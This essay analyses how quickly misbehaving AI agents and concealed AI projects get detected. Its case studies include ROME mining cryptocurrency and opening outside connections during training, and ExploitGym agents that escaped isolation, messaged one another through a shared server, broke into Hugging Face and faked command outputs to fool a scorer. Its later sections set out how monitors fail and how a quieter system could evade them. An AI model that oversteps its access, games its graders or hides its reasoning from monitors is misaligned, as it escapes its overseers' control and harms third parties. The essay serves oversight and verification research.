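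Teams at the Chinese company Alibaba developed ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. During training, it practised tasks by trial and error in sandboxes, isolated environments where it could run code. The developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the team met urgently early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

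The staff first suspected faulty network settings or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. They compared the alert times with the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, although no task required them. It had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have allowed remote access past the firewall.

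The developers didn't report the number of chips or how long the mining lasted, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. They did report that the first signal came from security monitoring, not from the training curves, which are graphs of how well a model is learning. The mining took computing power away from training, but nobody seems to have noticed the loss itself.

A cryptocurrency miner has to communicate with the outside world to earn anything, but a self-improving AI that used diverted chips to run its own experiments might send nothing past the firewall. The owner would then have to notice that chip time was missing.

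### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Of these tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI intended the agents attempting the tasks to work separately and without internet access. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, and they found ways to use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

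Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. By then the agents knew how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

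The agents took credentials and private data, and used other people's machines. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They worked from a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account at a third company. The models stayed on OpenAI's chips throughout, so this was an inside case that spread to other companies' systems, and OpenAI could still end it by stopping the runs.

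### Hugging Face noticed first

The agents extracted secrets from the first Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command there later that day, and within 13 hours of that command they had administrator access to several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to sort security signals. The company cut off the agents on Monday. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts their last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about two and a half days after they breached the first server.

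Hugging Face could have detected the attack sooner. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, concludes from the same timeline that Hugging Face's defences blocked repeated attempts over several days without anyone following them up. When the software connected the signals and detected an attack, the warning failed to get the staff's attention. SANS, which trains security professionals, adds that each early probe was too minor by itself to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

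Hugging Face correctly recognised the intruder as a system of autonomous AI agents, but it didn't know whose. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it thought the agents might be running on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one. It also reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

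OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, nine days after the breach. Its responders were investigating a new alert, which they had not connected to Hugging Face, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in the outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's software server and the same outside account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring had never alerted the researchers running the test.

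### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

An agent posted the first message on the server on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. That same day, other agents used leaked credentials to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service and route their traffic through it. The hosting was free and tiny, but this was one of the few times in these events that agents obtained hosting for themselves.

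On 26 June the agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and identified the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents then used the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. During the recovery, staff found unauthorised user accounts, took the server offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

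The detection lag therefore depends on what counts as recognition. If the alert of 27 June counts, recognition came one day after the agents took control of the server, and the alert led responders to the right test. If recognition means understanding that a large group of agents was cooperating to break into other systems, it came 69 days after the first message. The obstacle on 27 June was judging whether the behaviour mattered, and more sensors would not have changed that.

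OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning much more widely. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what to look for. Under its new rules, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the doubt that let the test continue in June would have been a reason to stop it.

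### 19 July on OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI discovered what had happened after an alert about a separate episode, in which agents attacked the company's research computers. In one test, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the software server, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had evidently not removed everything the earlier agents left behind, because it did not yet know how much there was.

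A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. That is quick for a Sunday by many companies' standards, but the agents did much of the damage before then. At 14:43 they were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had broken out of their container and controlled the machine running it. They also created new entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

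In this case the activity was detected quickly, and most of the harm came from the delay in responding. Stopping the tests was not enough. Responders also spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabling 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

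### People who steal computing power

People have been stealing cloud capacity for years, usually to mine cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice charged Charles Parks with defrauding two large cloud companies of $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021. Parks opened accounts under several personal and company names and persuaded the providers to give him more capacity and let him pay later. When they asked about suspicious usage and unpaid balances, he deflected their questions. He pleaded guilty in December 2024.

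At $3 per chip-hour, the same sum would rent about 200 H100s for the full eight months. The providers had noticed the signs but took Parks for a growing customer who was late with his payments. An escaped system that couldn't pay might look much the same and get a similar grace period.

In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the account holder's expense. It estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, enough to buy roughly 6,000 researcher-days of AI work at the price used earlier for a hosted model. A daily spending alert could reveal the theft by the next morning, but an owner who checked only the monthly bill might not notice for weeks.

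The best general figures on time to discovery come from companies that investigate break-ins. Google's Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders spent a median of 11 days in a victim's systems before anyone detected them. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the break-in and 26 days when an outside party such as the police warned the victim. In 57% of cases the victim first heard from someone outside, including the attackers. These figures cover break-ins of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly stolen computing power is discovered. They suggest that Hugging Face was quick and that OpenAI's nine days were fairly typical.

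| Case | Signal | Who noticed | Time to recognition | First interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Outgoing traffic | Alibaba's staff, from a firewall alert | Not given | Faulty settings or an outside intruder |
| Control of OpenAI's software server, from 26 June | Network scanning, then a crash | OpenAI's responders | 9 days to find the full compromise | A test behaving oddly |
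| Breach of Hugging Face, from 11 July | A combination of security signals | Hugging Face | About 2.5 days | AI agents of unknown origin |
| The same breach, as seen by OpenAI | Matching credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | 9 days | Another company's problem |
| OpenAI's research computers, 19 July | Unusual account activity | OpenAI's responders | Same day | Unrelated to Hugging Face |
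| Parks's cloud accounts | Suspicious usage and unpaid bills | The cloud companies | Scheme ran for about 8 months | A customer behind on payments |

The amount of computing itself raised questions only in the last case, where the provider was losing money on every hour. The agents in the ExploitGym tests were running on chips that OpenAI had assigned to them, so records of chip time would have shown nothing unusual.

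### Cases that nobody found

Like the smuggling prosecutions, these are only the cases that someone discovered. If a firewall catches the agents that cause suspicious traffic, the known cases will all involve suspicious traffic, regardless of what undetected agents are doing. The median of 11 days has the same bias.

Even when a company discovers a case, it may not make it public. Alibaba's developers chose to describe the mining in a paper about their training methods, but another company might have fixed the problem without disclosing it. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

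There is also direct evidence that some behaviour went unnoticed at the time. After the July attack, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs and found that models had occasionally learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. In one training run, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. The records already existed, but the company searched them in this way only because of a public incident.

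Searching thoroughly is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI credits to analyse roughly 1,300 records of individual agents and the messages on the board, and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. According to SANS, responders at Hugging Face couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

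### The agents were not trying to grow

The agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test, not to gather chips or money, and there is no sign that they tried to copy their weights to outside machines. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell. ROME diverted chips to mining, but its developers describe this as a side effect of training and report no attempt to use the proceeds.

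A system acquiring resources to grow would leave somewhat different traces. It would need to keep what it took, so an alarm after three weeks might still be useful, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in days. It would also have a reason to avoid attention that these agents mostly lacked. The agents did try to hide things, but from the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which agents had faked what a command did or returned, mostly in small tests, and they warn that they may have missed more sophisticated fakes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Investigators depend on these records, so it would be useful to know which logs each statement covers.

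### What a more careful system would change

Alarms on outgoing traffic work when the traffic looks suspicious or goes somewhere forbidden. A careful system inside a company would have less need to contact the outside world, so the firewall would detect little and the company would have to rely on knowing what its chips were doing. An escaped system can't avoid network traffic, but on a rented machine there may be nobody responsible for checking that traffic.

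If the system could pay its bills, the main clue would be the source of its money. If it stole from an account holder, the owner would get the bill. A careful thief might take less from each victim, but would then need more victims, any of whom might complain.

The July agents were also very noisy. They made thousands of attempts, crashed a server they depended on, and left credentials where investigators could find them. If they had made fewer mistakes, they would have set off fewer alerts. Hugging Face might still have caught them, since its software combined individually weak signals, but it would have had fewer signals to combine.

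Written reasoning is the signal whose future usefulness is hardest to predict. Some agents assumed that nobody would log their reasoning, so they wrote plainly about their plans to falsify their records. Monitors that read reasoning would catch agents like these early, but would be much less useful against a system that expected to be read and could plan without writing anything down.

A cautious system that made few attempts, took little from each source and avoided outside contact would also gain computing power slowly, and could stay small for a long time.

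## How likely is a concealed project to be found, and how soon?

Nobody has measured how likely a concealed AI project is to be found, or how soon. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips would probably be found within several years, because many people would have chances to notice it. One with a few thousand chips and a small, loyal staff might stay hidden for longer. Both judgements depend on how well weak signals combine, and the published estimates come from small groups of forecasters using their own judgement. A concealed project also employs people who know what it is and could reveal it, a weakness that an escaped system may not have.

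### Six layers, three of them made of people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six separate ways, or "layers", for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Three are the technical methods for watching known chips: built-in logging, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The paper treats satellite images and public information only as supplements because they are less robust.

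The paper argues that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, though this is a goal for future research. It predicts that a cheating state could get around the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems, while the three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Sensors also have to be attached to chips that inspectors know about, so they help only indirectly against a hidden building, by confirming that all the known chips are where they should be and are being used as their owners say.

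A whistleblower programme lets staff report violations privately and with protection, often for a reward. Its value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.998^500, or 63%. With 50 people, it is under 10%. The 0.2% is invented, and people in one organisation don't decide independently, but the number who know still matters a great deal. A state can keep the secret from most of its staff. Builders and electricians, for example, need only know that they are working on a data centre.

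Interviews can get information from people who would never volunteer it. Inspectors question engineers separately and look for contradictions, for instance about where someone worked last year or why a team stopped publishing. This requires an agreement that gives inspectors access to staff, and it fails if the staff can lie consistently. Better lie detectors would help, though a government could also use them to persecute its citizens.

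Intelligence services can recruit an insider, break into a network or intercept messages without anyone's permission, and they have done all of this against weapons programmes for decades. But other countries can't easily check what a service reports, and the service may withhold its evidence for fear of exposing the source. The think tank IFP recommends that US agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power without waiting for a treaty.

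Inspections usually follow a lead from one of these methods, because inspectors are good at establishing what a building contains but poor at choosing which building to visit. In a challenge inspection, they visit a site that the host state never declared, at short notice. The state can refuse to let them in, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement can treat refusal itself as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already presume something similar. However, an innocent state might also refuse, to protect military secrets in the building.

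*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and combine nearly all of these methods. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power data, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Interviews would help enforce a ban on dangerous research, which may need few chips. Because the treaty would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, inspectors who found a rack or two of AI chips in a warehouse would not have to prove what the chips were doing.

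### How weak signals add up

Suppose that three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a project. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing:

*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125*

If three methods each have an independent 50% chance of detecting a concealed project, the project escapes all three 12.5% of the time. With six such methods, it escapes 1.6% of the time. This is the main attraction of layered verification, but it depends heavily on the layers being independent, and the paper calls its layers only "largely independent".

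Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies are all likely to miss a project whose staff is small, well vetted and isolated. If half of all concealed projects are careful and half are careless, each of these three layers of detection might catch 20% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. Each layer would then catch 50% on average, but the three together would miss 0.8³ = 51% of the careful projects and under 1% of the careless ones, or 26% overall. Three layers that each caught 50% and failed independently would miss only 12.5%.

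| Layers, each catching half of projects on average | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if half of projects are careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 13% |

Doubling the number of detection layers from three to six cuts a project's chance of escaping detection eightfold if the layers fail independently, but only by half if their failures are correlated. A new layer therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. Someone who already had good human sources would gain more from chip records than from a second set of human sources, even if chip records were the weaker method on their own.

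### False leads

Adding layers also adds false alarms. By Koopmanschap and Barten's counts, a 1% false-alarm rate gives up to 300 false leads among data centres above 0.1 MW, or about 13 among the roughly 1,325 that may reach 10 MW. Perhaps one site is the concealed project, so even if the method is certain to flag it, a building flagged in the wider search has about a 1 in 300 chance of being it.

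A second method can reduce the false leads or the misses, but not both. The table assumes two independent methods that each detect the true site half the time and flag 1% of innocent sites.

| When analysts follow up a site | Chance of catching the true site | False leads from 1,325 sites | False leads from 30,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method flags it, and there is no other | 50% | 13 | 300 |
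| Either of the two flags it | 75% | 26 | about 600 |
| Both flag it | 25% | 0.1 | 3 |

The 12.5% figure for three layers assumed that any single alarm is enough to prompt an inspection. Governments that inspect only when several sources agree would waste few visits but miss most projects. Several sources can also flag an innocent site for the same reason. Satellites and electricity records would both flag a bitcoin mine, for example, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

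The time spent following up leads adds to the detection lag. If a government can properly investigate ten sites a month, it gets through 13 leads in about six weeks. Three hundred leads take two and a half years, and it would reach the true site after 15 months on average. An insider's tip that names a building avoids this queue, which is a strong argument for spending money on human sources even if few ever come forward.

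### How the chance grows with time

A project that escapes notice this month may not escape next month. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, *m*, then the chance that someone has found the project within *t* months is

*1 − (1 − m)^t*

If the monthly chance of detection, *m*, is 3%, the chance that a project has been found is 1 − 0.97^12, or 31%, after one year, 52% after two years and 84% after five. Even a small monthly chance would therefore expose most projects eventually, but at 3%, half would stay hidden for nearly two years or longer.

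The monthly chance of discovery is unlikely to stay constant. Buying chips and constructing a building expose a project more than running it does, though a repair, a dismissed employee or a delivery of new chips may later raise the risk again. The chance also differs between careful and careless projects. If half of projects have a 5% monthly chance of discovery and half have a 1% chance, the average starts at 3%, but only 70% are found within five years, compared with 84% if every project had a constant 3% chance. By then, 92% of the projects still hidden are careful ones, and the average monthly chance of discovery has fallen close to 1%.

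The same formula shows how much finding nothing should reassure a government. Suppose a government initially puts the chance that a rival has a secret project at 20%, and its search has a 3% chance each month of finding such a project if it exists. After two years of finding nothing, its estimate should fall to about 11%. That might not reassure a government enough if it fears being left behind.

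### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed public attempt to quantify a concealed AI project. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and monitor each other's chips. A supplement to the scenario estimates how much China could hide.

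The team estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, though Washington might well suspect one. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later. The estimate assumes that China begins one year before the agreement and runs the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

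If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, 1.5 million H100-equivalents of new chips would draw about 330 MW in early 2030. To keep every site at or below 10 MW, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, a concealed project would need more than 30 buildings, each with its own staff and power supply.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two governments would find the rest. Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would trace the others through sales records from companies like Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors would then monitor the chips in licensed sites. Alexander says this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the team's interval, so it is better read as a cautious upper bound than as a forecast.

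The record of chip smuggling suggests that the ceiling may not be cautious enough. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 360,000 of the H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025 are undocumented, or 1.8% of the world's total at that time. The comparison is rough because smugglers had more than a year, faced weak enforcement, and sold to many separate buyers. Collecting those chips for a single project would have created new traces. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, hardly any smuggling went undocumented. Still, the team's interval depends on the United States doing much better than it has so far.

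How fast the project progresses after the diversion matters as much. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research. A reader calculated that the project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044 and asked why it would need more than ten years to do what the leaders were one year from doing. The team answered that computing power drives progress and the project would have very little.

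That answer is consistent with Forethought's assumption about how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Under that assumption, a project with a two-hundredth of the world's research computing power would progress about 24 times more slowly than the world as a whole, and about nine times more slowly than a single leading company with a fifth of that power. So a delay of a decade or more is plausible if hardware matters as much as the team believes. That estimate would be far too long if someone found a much more efficient way of training AI, as several people who commented on the scenario expect.

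The team gives such a project less than a 10% chance of success, according to a passage that a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted. To succeed, the project must both stay undetected and progress fast enough, so this figure doesn't tell us how likely detection is. For example, a project with a 50% chance of staying hidden and a 20% chance of progressing fast enough could succeed just 10% of the time. The team also says that a project of this size would very likely be discovered by 2040, but it is less sure of that without advances in lie detection and in AI auditing methods that protect secrets.

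The team reports that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could easily improve the analysis. Readers also disagreed. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70% if governments had already destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. This reader added that most chips break after about five years, so a long project would have to shrink or buy replacements and risk exposure again. Another objected that the 10% figure leaves out part of the motive, since a state could gain from an agreement that slowed its rival even if its own secret project failed.

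The team also thinks the danger from a small project depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage while monitored companies kept improving their AI with far more hardware. If all legal development stopped for decades, a state with the same cluster might slowly overtake everyone else. Searchers would then have many more years to find the cluster, but they would also have to find much smaller projects.

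### Secret nuclear programmes

Secret nuclear programmes are the closest historical comparison. Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and inspectors uncovered its scale only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Some of the work was done at a research centre that international inspectors visited regularly. Iran started its centrifuge programme in 1985, and an exiled opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Syria started building a reactor in about 2001, and Israel obtained decisive evidence of it in 2007.

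These programmes stayed hidden for about ten, seventeen and six years. Three discoveries in 33 years of concealment imply a chance of discovery of roughly 0.8% a month. At that rate, 17% of projects would be found within two years and 60% within ten. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and they exclude any programme that was never found. Foreign governments also had suspicions before the evidence became public, so they recognised the threat sooner than these figures suggest. Even so, determined states have hidden very large programmes for years from intelligence services that were looking for them.

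Methods have improved since then, partly because of these failures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the discovery in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The exposure of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network led analysts to combine trade and shipping data. People looking for hidden AI projects could start with these methods instead of inventing them after a crisis.

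An AI project is in some respects easier to detect than a nuclear weapons project. A centrifuge plant that can make enough uranium for one bomb a year needs less than a megawatt, while 10,000 H100-equivalents need ten megawatts. Chips also wear out, whereas plutonium remains usable for generations.

In other respects, a concealed AI project is much harder to find than a nuclear one. Inspectors have long concentrated on the production of bomb material because, as Allison and Herzog explain, it gives off detectable emissions or needs large, visible plants. A weapon can be designed and assembled in a small laboratory, where the work is difficult to observe. A few particles of enriched uranium on a cloth can prove what a building was for, but AI chips give off only heat and electrical noise, as other computers do, and so leave no comparable trace. Owning the chips is also weaker evidence, since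 thousands of companies have them, while almost no one has an innocent reason to own weapons-grade uranium.

Software, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. A state that steals a trained model skips the most expensive part of the work, and destroying its data centre doesn't destroy copies stored elsewhere. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes little, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long used 8 kilograms as its reference quantity. But the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

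Good detection can also change what states attempt. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hiding a weapons programme, sprinting openly for a bomb, and hedging, which means building up the technology legally while postponing the decision to make a weapon. States tend to hedge when they expect to be caught. A government could hedge in AI by building large, declared data centres and keeping the option of taking them over, and a search for hidden buildings would never reveal that plan.

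### Does AI help hiders more than seekers?

Allison and Herzog argue that it may. They compare a state's ability to evade detection, P, with the world's ability to detect, D, and track the difference over time:

*RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)*

The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the hider's capability, P, minus the seeker's capability, D, so a positive value favours the hider. The index starts at −30, in the seeker's favour, with P at 20 and D at 50. P then rises along a smooth curve, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons and a weapons programme can use it too. D rises in steps, because governments usually pay for new detection methods only after a crisis. New tools may also sit unused for years while officials argue about sovereignty, secrecy and testing. If AI progress is fast enough, P can overtake D between two steps.

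Allison and Herzog make clear that their numbers are invented, and the model is meant to organise thinking rather than predict anything. Its conclusion follows largely from the shapes they chose for the two curves. Seekers also use AI already, to examine satellite images, spot odd patterns in trade and tell earthquakes from nuclear tests. A single breakthrough in this work could raise D sharply. AI advice may help a state plan its purchases, but the project would still need physical equipment, and 10,000 chips give off ten megawatts of heat.

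AI could likewise both help and hinder intelligence work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but also spread so much noise and disinformation that human sources will matter more. But a security service could also use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their agents, making those sources harder to keep.

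A concealed project to build self-improving AI has a further advantage that nuclear programmes never had, because its AI could replace some of its researchers. Each replacement would leave one fewer person who might talk, contradict a colleague in an interview or accept money from a foreign service. The three layers that governments could use soonest would therefore weaken as the project succeeded, and detection would depend more on the chips, buildings and power supply.

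## Would an alarm leave enough time to act?

At today's pace of AI progress, a developer that notices trouble within days has time to stop it. Governments that need most of a year to act would face much more capable AI than when the trouble began. Authority to act matters as much as speed. A developer can switch off its own machines without asking anyone, but outsiders have no comparable power, and the main reporting laws don't treat an AI's acquisition of chips or money as an incident in itself.

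### Growth during the delay

METR tracks progress by giving AI agents tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. According to Kinniment and colleagues, this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

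The growth during a delay is

*2^((detection lag + response lag) / doubling time)*

Suppose that analysts need six months to recognise a problem and governments need three more to respond. Horizons would double 2.5 times in those nine months, growing by a factor of about 5.7. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. If a developer watching its own machines needs two days to notice a problem and one to respond, horizons would grow by only 2% in that time.

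A software intelligence explosion would leave much less time to act. Forethought gives a 40% chance of three years' progress in four months or less, which would be at least nine times the recent pace. At nine times today's pace, AI time horizons would double every 12 days.

| Both lags together | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
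| 1 month | 1.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | About 6 million times |

At the pace behind the last figure, nine months would bring almost seven years of progress at today's rate, and no measure designed for current models would still be useful at the end. The figure isn't a forecast, since it would turn 27 hours into some 80,000 years of work.

These factors apply to leading developers, and a smaller system would improve more slowly. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for fixed hardware, a concealed project with 10,000 chips would progress about 16 times more slowly than a developer with a million. In nine months it would make about 17 days' worth of the leader's progress, and its horizon would grow by about 11%. A long detection lag is therefore less harmful than the factor of 5.7 suggests, unless the project can copy the leaders' methods. An escaped system with few chips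 would also improve slowly, but it could use the nine months to spread.

### Why the time horizon is only a proxy

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change to the 3.6-month doubling time would put the nine-month growth factor between about 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

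Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mostly affects comparisons with older models, since the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

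A bigger concern is that METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, so the time horizon may overstate how quickly AI is learning to run research by itself.

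Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth factor, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that performance on real work is improving more slowly than the 3.6-month figure implies.

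Whether a system can still be stopped depends on particular abilities, such as breaking into other machines or resisting a shutdown. Even a perfect measure of task length would not show when a system becomes impossible to stop, because task length could grow by a factor of 5.7 while the system gained several of these abilities or none. A model might also gain one of them between two measurements.

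### On the developer's own machines

An alarm from a monitor at an AI company must reach the staff on call and then someone with authority to stop the job. Nobody outside the company has to agree. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July, and under a newer rule the company aims for about an hour. Even if capabilities doubled every 12 days, they would hardly change in that time, though a fast intruder could do a lot of damage. Doubt about whether the warning matters can delay a company for weeks.

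If the company has ordered the self-improvement itself, outsiders have to stop it, and they have much less power to do so. California's main law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, SB 53 lacked the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers cover what a company puts on the market and would not obviously halt its internal research.

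A government can also go to court. The agents' activity at Hugging Face ended on 13 July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's attorney general announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November, asking for binding orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices. The state filed the suit four months after the attack ended, which is long enough for time horizons to double. A judge can grant an emergency order much faster, but the state would first need evidence, and the company holds most of it.

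### A cloud company and its paying customer

Once a system has left its developer, the developer must find out where it is running and persuade the owner of those machines to act. Suppose the developer tells a cloud company that one of its customers, a small software firm that has paid every bill, is really a stolen copy of the developer's model. The cloud company could suspend the account within minutes. Its contract probably allows this if a customer breaks the law, threatens other customers' security or stops paying, but a customer suspected of being an AI may have done none of these things.

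The cloud company also has reasons to hesitate. Signs of automation are weak evidence, and if the accusation is wrong, the company will have cut off a genuine customer on another company's word and may have to pay damages.

Evidence of a crime makes the decision easier. The developer could allege theft of trade secrets and ask a court for an order, or police could get a warrant to seize the servers. Payment companies might also withdraw their services, which would give the provider an ordinary reason to close the account. The hardest case is a system that sells honest work and pays its bills. The provider could still refuse to serve it, but would be relying on its own judgement and its contract, with no clear public rule to follow.

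Freezing a rented machine is often better than deleting it. The provider can restore the service if the suspicion proves false, and investigators can search the frozen machine for the addresses of other copies of the AI.

### Copies in other places

Closing one account is enough only if there is one copy. A simple calculation shows how quickly responders must work when there are more:

*copies next month = copies now × (1 − q) × (1 + g)*

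If each copy of an escaped system that survives a month's removals then makes one new copy, responders must remove more than half of the copies every month to reduce the total. Starting from 100 copies, removing 90% a month would leave 20 after one month and 4 after two, while removing 40% would leave 120 and then 144. These rates are invented, and the system's income would limit how many copies it could run. The removal rate would also probably fall over time, because responders would find the easiest copies first.

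Delay increases the number of running copies of the AI that must be removed. If that number doubles every month, it will be eight times as large after three months of argument over who should act.

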